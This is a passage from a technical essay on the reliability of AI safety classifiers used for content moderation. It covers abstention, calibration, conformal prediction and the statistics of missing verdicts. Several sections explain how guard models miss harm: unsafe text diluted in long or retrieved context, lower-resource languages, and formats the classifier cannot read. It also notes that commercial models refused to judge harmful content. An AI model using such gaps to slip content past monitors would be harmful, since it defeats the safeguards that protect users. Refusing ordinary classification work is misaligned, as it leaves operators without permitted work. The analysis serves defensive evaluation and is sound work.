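Every service missed more of the implicit hate than the explicit hate. Google's figures for missed hate were low, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless items in the first dataset and 50% in the second. In every case, an unflagged item was still less risky than an unchecked one, so these checks are weak but have some value. The datasets also differ in ways other than explicitness, such as text length. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests between March and July 2024, before OpenAI released its current model, so the figures may no longer describe the services.

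### Languages that the classifier accepts

Abdullahi and colleagues also machine-translated their rules and conversations into African languages. After discarding poor translations, they had 2,307 test examples in ten languages. When the conversations were in an African language and the rules stayed in English, NeMoGuard's F1 score fell from 36.9 to 1.8, and another classifier, Qwen3Guard, fell from 63.7 to 30.3. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which scored highest of the eight classifiers in English, fell from 97.3 to 84.9. Remaining translation errors may account for some of these losses. PolyGuard, which was built for several languages, scored slightly higher in the African languages (60.5) than in English (58.3).

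Results from newer chat models suggest that such losses are avoidable. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test, which uses harmful prompts in ten languages, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers in lower-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili at a rate within 1% of their rate in languages such as English and Chinese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

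Both tests measured how chat models respond to harmful requests, but a separate classifier is often a smaller or older model. A company that uses a new chat model with an old classifier cannot assume the classifier has improved as well.

### Harmful text among harmless text

The largest losses come from surrounding a harmful passage with harmless text. Chen and colleagues placed passages labelled safe or unsafe in filtered Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall on unsafe passages fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages that the classifiers correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points.

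Llama Guard 3's recall, for example, fell from 66.1% on the shortest inputs to 14.5% on the longest. If 3% of inputs are harmful, a clean result from it lowers the probability of harm to 1.1% for the shortest inputs, but only to 2.6% for the longest. Another classifier, ShieldGemma, flagged none of the longest inputs. It returned a normal "safe" verdict every time, with a likelihood ratio of 1, so running it was no better than not running it.

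Recall seems to fall mainly because other text dilutes the unsafe passage, rather than because the input is long. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, average recall fell from 85% to 68%. When they used Wikipedia text as the filler, it fell from 76% to 25%.

They also examined attention weights in six of the classifiers to see how this happens. Each classifier is a language model that outputs its verdict after processing the whole input, and the attention weights determine how much each earlier passage contributes to that verdict. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five. The score for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell with it, and in many cases the verdict changed to "safe".

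Added text can change a classifier's verdict even when the input is not very long. Many applications look up documents related to a user's question and attach them before sending it to the model. One study compared five classifiers' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia extracts attached. On average, the extracts flipped 10.9% of verdicts, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts flipped and 90% of those flips going from correct to wrong, so it missed about 22% of the questions only because of the added text.

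The classifiers were also unstable when judging responses. Adding the documents flipped 8.4% of verdicts on 54,179 responses from eight models. In a hand-checked sample of 150 flips, 64% were for the worse. On harmless questions, only about a third of flips were for the worse. The documents seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes the classifiers miss real harm.

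A single document caused most of the flips, and adding more made little difference, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. Dilution could still explain the result, because each document had at least 1,000 characters and could outweigh a one-sentence question by itself. The study covered only one collection of documents and five classifiers, two of which were general-purpose models that the researchers had adapted for the task.

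She and her colleagues also tried telling the classifiers to ignore the documents. When the five classifiers were judging questions, this reduced flips in three, but in four a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

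## When a classifier should decline to answer

The classifiers in that study had to give a verdict on every question, even when the attached documents pushed them towards the wrong one. A classifier could instead abstain, which means explicitly declining to give a verdict. The theory of when to abstain goes back to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design had one channel for each character and another for rejecting the input. Chow's 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprints in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, assigns a loss to errors, rejections and correct readings, and defines the best system as the one with the lowest expected loss.

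### Allow, block or review

Suppose a site can allow an image, block it or send it to a human reviewer. A missed harm costs 100, a wrongful block costs 5 and a review costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the reviewer is always right. If the probability of harm is p, the expected costs are:

- allow: 100p
- block: 5(1 − p)
- review: 1

Allowing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 100p is less than 1, that is, when p is below 1%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 80%. Between 1% and 80%, reviewing has the lowest expected loss.

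The table applies these costs to the earlier example, in which 3% of a site's images are hateful. The last row assumes that users also report a flagged image, that they are 50 times as likely to report a hateful image as one that isn't, and that their reports are independent of the classifier's errors.

| Image | Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, not flagged | 0.32% | 0.32 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
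| Not checked | 3% | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Review |
| Flagged | 36% | 36 | 3.2 | 1 | Review |
| Flagged and reported | 97% | 97 | 0.17 | 1 | Block |

A program that reads the unchecked image's score of 0 as a probability will allow the image, with an expected loss of 3 instead of 1. The classifier's flag alone is also too weak to justify blocking an image, since nearly two in three flagged images are harmless.

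If the site had no reviewers, it should switch from allowing to blocking at 5/105, or about 4.8%. At that point both actions have an expected cost of about 4.8, so a review that cost more than this would never be worthwhile.

Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with a paper on how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states Chow's rule, which is to reject an input if the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of 0.1, for example, the threshold is 90%. The moderation example needs two thresholds because a missed harm counts 20 times as much as a wrongful block.

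*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Mixed evidence, unfamiliar inputs and declared gaps

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the evidence is mixed. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends playing a video game, and more training examples of the same sentence would not settle which. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike the training data, as with a hateful meme in a format that appeared after training ended, and more data would help.

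A third case is a declared gap, which is something the provider knows in advance that its classifier cannot check. For example, OpenAI's service cannot check a photograph for hate, even if the photograph is not novel, because it looks like thousands in the training data, and not ambiguous, because any human would see at once whether it is hateful.

A classifier can also abstain on a declared gap in its coverage without estimating confidence. If it doesn't cover hate in images, for example, a short program could compare each request with the declared coverage and abstain for that category before the model runs. Some novelty filters also act before the model, but they have to estimate how unusual each input is, and someone has to choose a threshold for "too unusual". A category that accepts only text needs no such threshold. Language is a partial exception, because the program has to identify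 the language first and may get it wrong. After the classifier abstains, Chow's rule still applies, with the prior as the probability of harm.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

The answer rate is the share of inputs on which a classifier gives a verdict. Papers on abstention usually call it "coverage", which is confusing here because a classifier can answer every request while covering few harms and modalities. A lower answer rate should mean fewer errors among the answers if the classifier abstains on the right inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that neither extreme is useful in practice, since a very high answer rate gives too many wrong answers and a very low one gives hardly any answers.

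*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this trade-off for six general-purpose language models acting as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence, the probability it assigned to that verdict. Hu then removed the least confident half of the verdicts, as if a site had sent those items to human reviewers. The error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo-2-7B improved less, and a quarter of its remaining verdicts were wrong.

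*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models on cases from six online communities. When limited to verdicts with at least 80% confidence, Jev answered 48.7% of cases and its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 84.5%. Laya's confidence often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so abstaining when confidence was low would not reliably remove its errors.

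The error rate can be misleading when harm is rare. If 3% of images are hateful, a service that returned "not hateful" for every image, without processing any of them, would have an answer rate of 100% and an error rate of only 3%, but every error would be a missed harm. The average cost would be 3 per image, three times the cost of sending everything to reviewers. A site that limits errors therefore needs a separate limit on missed harms, because a service that checks nothing could meet the error limit.

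### Calibration of guard models

Thresholds such as 1% and 80% work only if the classifier's probabilities are roughly right. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. If a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is about 95%, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points. The final figure is the average gap, weighted by group size.

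By this measure, all six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident, with average gaps of about 13 to 37 points. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, reduced the gaps by a factor of 2.8 to 6. That number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 for these models. Dividing by 2.7 turns a reported 1% probability of harm into about 15%.

That correction suits a test in which half the items are harmful. On a site where only 3% are, the same evidence would imply about a 0.6% probability of harm, which is below the threshold for allowing the item. A developer who calibrates a classifier on a balanced benchmark therefore has to adjust its probabilities for the share of harmful items on the site before applying the thresholds.

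Temperature scaling does not change how verdicts rank by confidence, so a site that always reviews the least confident half would review the same items before and after scaling. Scaling might change how a site that uses cost thresholds treats many items.

Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models built to classify harm. Their average gap was 13 points on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. But *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of the most accurate guards in its tests, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates. It also found that errors made with more than 90% confidence, which would usually escape review, were substantially more common with Qwen3Guard than with the paper's own guard.

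Some guards rarely produce intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict were at 0 or 1. Under the costs above, the site would almost never use its reviewers with this guard, because almost none of the scores would fall between 1% and 80%. In the same study, a guard that gave a label without reasoning had an average calibration gap of 4.3 points.

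*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3's scores varied between paraphrases of the same reply, and that smaller guards were even less consistent. Two replies with the same meaning could therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### A guarantee without accurate probabilities

Conformal prediction can control errors even if a model's probabilities are wrong. It tries each possible label on a new post and measures how strange the post would be with that label, compared with earlier posts whose correct labels are known. The label's p-value is the share of posts at least as strange. The method keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level, such as 5%.

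Suppose a post has a p-value of 40% for "harmless" and 2% for "harmful". The classifier answers "harmless" because only that label's p-value exceeds 5%. If both p-values exceed 5%, the classifier abstains because the post is ambiguous. If neither does, it abstains because the post is novel and would be unusual under either label.

The guarantee is that the correct label will be missing from the set of kept labels 5% of the time. This is not the error rate of the answers. An empty set is always an error by this definition, and a set with both labels never is, so Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive:

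error rate of answers = (chosen level − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single-label sets

For example, suppose out of 1,000 posts, 10 have no label left, 600 have one and 390 have both. At the 5% level, the method should make 50 errors. The 10 posts with no label are all errors, so the other 40 must be among the 600 with one label, an error rate of 6.7%. A site could estimate this rate for a large batch of posts without labelling any of them.

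The guarantee requires the old and new posts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the new posts differ systematically from the old ones, for example because slang has changed or users who write in another language have joined. It also fails if attackers study the classifier and write posts to defeat it.

A classifier with a 5% error rate over all posts could also mislabel every harmful post if only 3% are harmful. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction solves this by setting a separate error level for each label. With a level of 1% for "harmful", the classifier would answer "harmless" for at most 1% of harmful posts. However, it may often decline to answer. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, which used this variant with a simple model and 100 initial training examples, no setting brought the rejection rate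 below about 60%.

### A second model that judges the verdict

The confidence estimate can also come from a separate model. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes one for services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' inputs. Staff can't label those inputs, so they can't measure how often the classifier is wrong. The second model is trained on labelled data from elsewhere. It takes an input and the classifier's verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct.

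They tested the idea on 13 public datasets, including harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, instructions hidden in documents, and harmless text. In each round, they trained the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, to imitate the move to unfamiliar traffic. The guardrails were Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

Qwen3Guard was wrong on about 32% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. Faulkner and colleagues ranked its verdicts by a second model's estimate of how likely each was to be correct. With the best second model, they could accept the top 36% of verdicts at an error rate of 10%, or the top 60% at an error rate of 20%. Across the three guardrails, the largest share they could accept at a 10% error rate ranged from about 24% to 36%. A service with a 10% error limit would therefore have to send most of its traffic to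 a stronger classifier or, where its privacy rules allowed, a human.

The result shows that an outside model can find many of a guardrail's mistakes, but not that an operator could reach 10% in practice. The researchers located the 10% point using the correct labels for the test data, which an operator who cannot read the inputs would not have. The operator also cannot rely on the second model's probabilities, because their average calibration gap was at least 20 points for every pairing of guardrail and second model. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank verdicts, not to estimate overall accuracy.

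Performance also varied widely between datasets. The most accurate method for Qwen3Guard gave GPT-5.4 ten worked examples and correctly judged 79% of the verdicts on average. Assuming that Qwen3Guard was always right would have scored 68%, but GPT-5.4 beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. In a stricter privacy setting, where the second model received only a scrambled fingerprint of each input, the service could accept fewer than 2% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts at a 10% error rate.

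### When an attacker chooses the inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds even if an attacker knows the classifier and its training data and can choose any test inputs. The classifier must be able to abstain, and the method needs access to the test inputs but not to their correct labels.

In the simplest example, each image has a single measurement between 0 and 10, and the harmful images are those within one unknown interval. The training data include harmful images at 4, 5 and 6, and the nearest harmless ones are at 2 and 9, so the interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A classifier that answers "harmful" from 4 to 6, abstains between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 9, and answers "harmless" elsewhere will never be wrong, whatever the attacker sends. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to guess in the uncertain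 ranges, and an attacker who knew the true interval could send only images that it guessed wrongly.

The problem is harder if all the training images are harmless. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, spread along the line. The harmful interval must fit between two neighbouring training images, but it could be in any of the gaps. A classifier that abstained in every gap would answer almost nothing. If it answered "harmless" everywhere instead, an attacker could send 10,000 images from the harmful interval and it would let them all through.

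The test inputs reveal an attack on that scale because many of them fall in the same gap. The classifier can abstain in any gap with more than ten test images and answer "harmless" everywhere else. The harmful interval lies within a single gap, so the classifier makes at most ten errors. If 1,000 ordinary users send images similar to the training data and nobody attacks, the classifier will needlessly abstain on about 0.6% of the images on average. Lowering the limit from ten images to five would halve the maximum number of errors but raise needless abstentions to about 11%.

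The general algorithm, Rejectron, starts with an ordinary classifier that fits the training data. It then searches for an alternative rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the test inputs. The true rule is one of the possible alternatives, and it disagrees with the classifier on every error, so the search would have continued if many errors remained.

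Goldwasser and colleagues bound two quantities at once: the share of test inputs on which the classifier errs, and the share of genuine inputs on which it needlessly abstains. With n training examples and n test inputs, both are at most

√(2d × log₂(2n) ÷ n) + log₂(1/δ) ÷ n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of possible rules is. For intervals on a line, d is 2. With 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and a δ of 1%, the bound is about 2.7%.

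Protection against arbitrary inputs requires much more data than ordinary learning, where test inputs resemble the training data. Halving the guaranteed error rate takes about four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on both quantities. For a family of rules with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, a 1% bound would take about 800 billion labelled examples, so the theorem gives no usable figure for current classifiers.

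The classifier may also have to abstain on every input that the attacker changes. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) accept this and assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, as Chow did. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst-case penalty over all rules that fit the training data. If an error has a penalty of 1, the average penalty is at most the abstention penalty times the share of inputs the attacker changed, plus a small remainder. For intervals and 100,000 examples, the remainder is about 0.08%, so most of the extra penalty arises only if there is an attack.

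Both guarantees assume that the correct label for each input never changes. The main results also assume that some rule in the family is always right. That is doubtful for hate speech, where moderators disagree and sites revise their policies. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule is wrong on 2% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and needless abstentions both stay below 5%.

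The detector also needs a batch of test inputs, but a site usually has to decide on each post as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the detector daily and removing offensive images later. That would limit how long an attack could continue but would not stop the first images from appearing.

The attack is easy to carry out. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. They then found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image by slightly changing a single pixel. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network designed to abstain, rejected 24% of the mixture, hardly more than the 21% it rejected when given only ordinary letters. When half the letters were capitals, which it had never seen in training, it rejected 46%, mostly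 the capitals. It could detect unfamiliar inputs, but the copies resembled its training data.

By contrast, a simple version of the algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to tell the training images from the test images, then rejected images that were clearly from the test set. On both mixtures, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

### Confidence on inputs that a model cannot assess

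The main objection to abstention is that models often give high confidence scores to inputs they cannot classify reliably. Abstaining when confidence is low would then miss silent gaps, where a classifier runs normally but performs poorly.

Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most classifiers learn only how likely each label is for a given input, not how common similar inputs were in training. Such a classifier can detect that an input is ambiguous, but not that it is unlike the training data. Suppose a classifier converts a measurement x into a probability of harm with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and all its training data lie between −2 and 2. It gives a probability of 88% at x = 2 and 99.995% at x = 10, so it becomes more confident as x moves further outside the training range.

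Hu's results are consistent with the objection. OLMo-2-7B had one of the smallest average calibration gaps of the six general-purpose models but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other. Its gap was 6 points on harmless items and 31 on harmful ones, so the average understated its overconfidence on harmful items. Among the guards, ShieldGemma missed about half of all harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 types. For types outside the policy, the gap in coverage is declared, so a developer could have identified it from the documentation without considering the model's confidence.

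A separate novelty detector would help with some silent gaps. Hendrickx and colleagues describe detectors that learn which inputs were common in training and reject inputs unlike them. But harmful content need not look unusual. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should be barred from public schools. The statement contains no slur or rare word, so a novelty detector would probably not reject it. A second model such as CorrectGuard's might do better, since it can learn which kinds of ordinary-looking content a guardrail tends to miss, but only if its own training data include similar mistakes.

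The objection therefore holds for silent gaps but not for declared ones, where abstention does not depend on the classifier's confidence. Testing can also turn some silent gaps into declared ones. Chen and colleagues showed that ShieldGemma flagged none of their longest inputs, so a developer could count the words in a text and decline to use ShieldGemma on texts of that length.

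## What recording missing results as zero does to statistics

Recording a score of 0 in a site's database when a classifier declines to give a verdict or never runs is a form of imputation, which means filling in a missing value with a substitute. Imputation can work well if the substitute is a good estimate. The best estimate for an unchecked input is the prior, the probability that it is harmful before anyone checks it, so 0 is always too low. These errors add up when someone uses thousands of results to measure how much harm a site carries or how well its classifier works.

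### One million items

Suppose a site receives 800,000 texts and 200,000 images in a month, and 1% of the texts and 3% of the images are harmful. The classifier labels every text correctly but cannot check images and always returns 0 for them.

| Result | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 0 |
| Checked, not flagged | 0 | 792,000 |
| Unchecked | 6,000 | 194,000 |

The true rate of harm is 14,000 in a million, or 1.4%. An analyst who treats the zeros as safe results will count 8,000 harmful items in a million and report 0.8%. One who drops the images will divide 8,000 by 800,000 and report 1%, which is right for text but too low for the site. Recall also depends on whether the analyst includes the images. It is 100% on text but 57% overall, because the classifier flags only 8,000 of the 14,000 harmful items.

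The 0.8% figure will also look very precise. If the analyst treats the month as a sample of the site's traffic, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78% to 0.82%, which excludes the true rate by a wide margin.

The reported rate can even fall while the true rate rises. Suppose that a year later the site still receives a million items a month, but 400,000 of them are images, and the rates of harm in texts and images haven't changed. The true rate has risen from 1.4% to 1.8%, while the zero-filled rate has fallen from 0.8% to 0.6%. If the provider then adds support for images, the reported rate will triple to 1.8% even though what users post hasn't changed.

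### Why the results are missing

Whether an analyst can recover the true rate depends on why results are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when analysts can safely ignore the process that causes the gaps. Statisticians now usually distinguish three such processes, which *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) briefly defines.

Results are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the data, observed or missing. Suppose a site's classifier handles texts and images perfectly, but a server fault loses a random tenth of its results. An analyst who drops the lost items will still get about 1.4%. Filling them with zeros gives 1.26%, so zero-filling is wrong even in the easiest case.

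Results are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the site has recorded, and not on the missing result itself. For example, a classifier might time out more often on long texts. Suppose 600,000 of the 800,000 texts are short, with 0.5% harmful, and 200,000 are long, with 2.5% harmful. Half the long texts time out, and harmful ones are no more likely to time out than harmless ones. The true rate is 1%, but dropping the timeouts gives 0.79% and recording them as zero gives 0.69%. The analyst can recover the true rate by calculating the rate among the checked texts of each length and weighting it by that length's share of all texts, since three quarters of 0.5% plus one quarter of 2.5% is 1%.

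Results are "missing not at random" if the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports a likely case. Commercial language models often rejected requests to judge whether content was harmful, because the requests might themselves contain harmful content. If a model refused half of the 8,000 harmful texts and none of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harm among texts would be about 0.5% instead of 1%, whether the analyst dropped the refusals or recorded them as zeros. Weighting by length wouldn't help, because harmful and harmless texts of the same length have different chances of refusal. Attackers deliberately create the same kind of gap when they pick a format that the classifier cannot read.

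In the million-item example, the gaps in the blind classifier's results depend only on modality, which the site records, so by the definition above the results are missing at random. But the correction that worked for long texts needs at least some checked items of each kind, and the classifier has checked no images, so the correction can't be used here. An analyst who takes "missing at random" to mean that the images resemble the texts will report 1%.

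The term "missing at random" is part of the problem. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that statisticians had used it inconsistently and sometimes unclearly. The econometrician Charles Manski uses a stricter definition in a recent paper: whether an outcome is missing must be independent of the outcome itself. By that definition the images are not missing at random, because 3% of them are harmful, compared with 1% of the texts.

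An analyst also cannot tell from the data alone why results are missing. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, advise researchers to find out the reasons and to test whether the gaps are associated with any recorded variable, but warn that some assumptions cannot be verified. Moderation sites are better placed than most to learn the reasons, because providers often document which inputs they cannot check.

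### Bounds that assume nothing

An analyst who knows nothing about the unchecked items can still say something about the total. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the possible range from the law of total probability:

overall rate = (rate among checked items × share checked) + (rate among unchecked items × share unchecked)

In the example, 80% of items were checked, and 1% of those were harmful. The rate among the other 20% is unknown. If none of the unchecked items are harmful, the overall rate is 0.8%. If all of them are, it is 0.8% + 20%, or 20.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the share of unchecked items.

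Zero-filling produces the lower bound. The site could therefore correctly report that at least 0.8% of its items are harmful, but it would be wrong to present 0.8% as an estimate. By the same reasoning, recall is between 3.8% and 100%. Both ranges would be as wide with ten months of data as with one, because each month adds unchecked images as well as texts.

A range from 0.8% to 20.8% is wide, but Manski argues that a wide range shows how little the data establish, and that researchers should face up to this. The statistician William Cochran found such results less useful in surveys. In 1954 he and two colleagues suggested a cautious treatment of people who didn't respond, based on the largest error they could cause, but he later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful.

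Assumptions can narrow the range. If images are harmful at least as often as texts, the lower bound rises to 1%. If no more than 10% of images are harmful, the upper bound falls to 2.8%. Assuming images and texts are harmful equally often reduces the range to a single number, 1%, which is wrong. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

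Another assumption is that several groups share the same rate. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put a patient's chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 50% and 60%, the only values in all three ranges. A company with several regional sites could combine their ranges the same way. But the assumption would be shaky, because users in a region where people post few images may differ in other ways.

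Collecting better data is usually more useful than making better assumptions. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) calculated bounds of this kind early in the pandemic, when most people had not been tested. It concluded that testing people at random would be a more satisfactory way to narrow the bounds than making stronger assumptions. A site can do the equivalent by having people label a random sample of images. Because the images are chosen at random, the labels for the rest are missing completely at random, and *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) notes that an analyst can then ignore how the gaps arose.

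The table shows 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, for samples that happen to contain exactly 3% harmful images.

| Images labelled | Harmful | Rate among images | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% to 100% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1.01% to 2.49% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 1.22% to 1.65% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.7% to 3.4% | 1.34% to 1.47% |

Even 100 labels rule out the zero-filled figure of 0.8%. With 1,000 labels, or one image in 200, the range for the overall rate shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than half a point, and recall must be between about 48% and 65%.

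The sample has to be random because images that users have reported, though easier to collect, are much more likely to be harmful than the rest. A real classifier also makes mistakes on text, so the site should label some unflagged texts too.

### Pollutants below the detection limit

Environmental chemists have faced a similar problem. *Learning Something From Nothing* defines a detection limit as the lowest concentration that a laboratory can report with high confidence, commonly 95% or 99%, is above zero. Chemists call a result below the limit a non-detect. According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, environmental health researchers have long replaced non-detects with zero, a fraction of the limit or the limit itself, and then treated the substitutes as real measurements.

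Suppose four wells contain 1, 2, 9 and 12 units of a pollutant, and the detection limit is 5. The true average is 6. Replacing the two readings below the limit with zeros gives 5.25, replacing them with half the limit gives 6.5, and replacing them with the limit itself gives 7.75. Dropping them gives 10.5, by far the worst estimate.

Helsel (2006) warns in *Fabricating data* that substitution can hide real differences and correlations or produce false ones, and considers it generally unacceptable in scientific research. A change of equipment, for example, can create a false trend. If a laboratory lowers its detection limit from 10 to 2 and always records non-detects as half the limit, the recorded values for clean wells will drop from 5 to 1 although the water is the same. The zero-filled rate of harm fell for a similar reason when the site's users began posting more images.

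A non-detect, however, is still a measurement. The chemist knows that each of the two low wells contains between 0 and 5 units, so the average of all four must be between 5.25 and 7.75. An unchecked image has no such limit. *Administrative Censoring* adds that substitution may do negligible harm if few samples fall below the limit and the limit is small compared with most measurements. Only the first condition has an equivalent in moderation. If one item in 10,000 is unchecked, recording those items as zero can lower the reported rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

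US drinking water rules for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, treat a low result differently from a missing one. Suppose a laboratory reports 3 nanograms per litre of PFOA, one of these chemicals. This is below 4, the level set for reliable measurement, so under *Compliance requirements* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) it counts as zero in the annual average that determines whether the water is legal. But eCFR's *Control of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2024) forbids replacing the reported value with zero when deciding how often to test. Since 3 is above the trigger level of 2, the utility must test every quarter. If it misses a sample, it commits a monitoring violation, and the average uses only the samples it collected instead of counting the missed one as zero.

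### Unreadable heart scans

In medicine, the usual dispute is over how to count tests that ran but produced nothing usable. Coronary CT angiography is a heart scan that looks for narrowed arteries, and calcium in the vessel walls can make parts of the image unreadable. Schütz's doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), pooled 26 studies of the scan with 2,298 patients. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, fell from 98.2% when he dropped unreadable scans to 92.7% when he counted them all as wrong answers. Schütz and his colleagues argue that the second approach, called "intention to diagnose", shows more realistically how useful the scan is.

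In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies and disagreed. The table gives their estimates. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whose scan is negative.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
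| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues point out that dropping unreadable scans can give the right sensitivity and specificity even if sick patients have more of them than healthy ones. This works if, among patients with the same true condition, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. Even then, dropping unreadable scans can distort the estimate of how common the disease is. In one of their simulations, 10% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones had unreadable scans, and dropping these overstated the disease rate by 9.6%. The assumption about readability could also fail, for instance if the scans that calcium obscures are also the ones doctors would have misread.

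The two sides are measuring different things. Dropping the unreadable scans estimates how accurate the scan is when it gives an answer, and counting them as wrong shows how often it fails to give a correct one. Both figures are useful, as are the 100% recall on text and the 57% overall in the moderation example. The figure that matters for a decision depends on what happens to the unreadable cases. A doctor who gets an unreadable scan can order another test, so counting it as a clean result would misrepresent the scan's accuracy. But a program that publishes every image scoring 0 treats unchecked images as harmless, so its actual recall is 57%.

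*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting positive, indeterminate and negative results separately, in a table with three rows instead of two. The million-item table above has this form, and a reader can calculate any of the competing figures from it. But Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that only a third of the diagnostic studies in systematic reviews from 2005 to 2011 adequately reported their inconclusive results and how they handled them.

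They also describe a bias that arises when researchers confirm the true condition mainly in patients who tested positive. Sick patients who tested negative then tend to drop out of the calculation, and sensitivity looks too high. The same bias arises when a site's reviewers see only flagged items. In the million-item example, the reviewers would confirm 8,000 harmful items, all of them flagged, and could conclude that recall was 100%.

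### Benchmarks that score a blank as an answer

Benchmarks also need a rule for missing verdicts, and some rules reward guessing. On a benchmark made of the million items, the blind classifier, which returns "harmless" for every image, gets all the texts and 194,000 of the images right, for an accuracy of 99.4%. If it abstained on images instead, and the benchmark counted abstentions as errors, it would score 80%. *Case as Judge* (2026) counts them this way, as a miss for the item's true class. This makes sense if every item needs an automatic decision, but it gives a developer who wants a high score no reason to let the classifier abstain.

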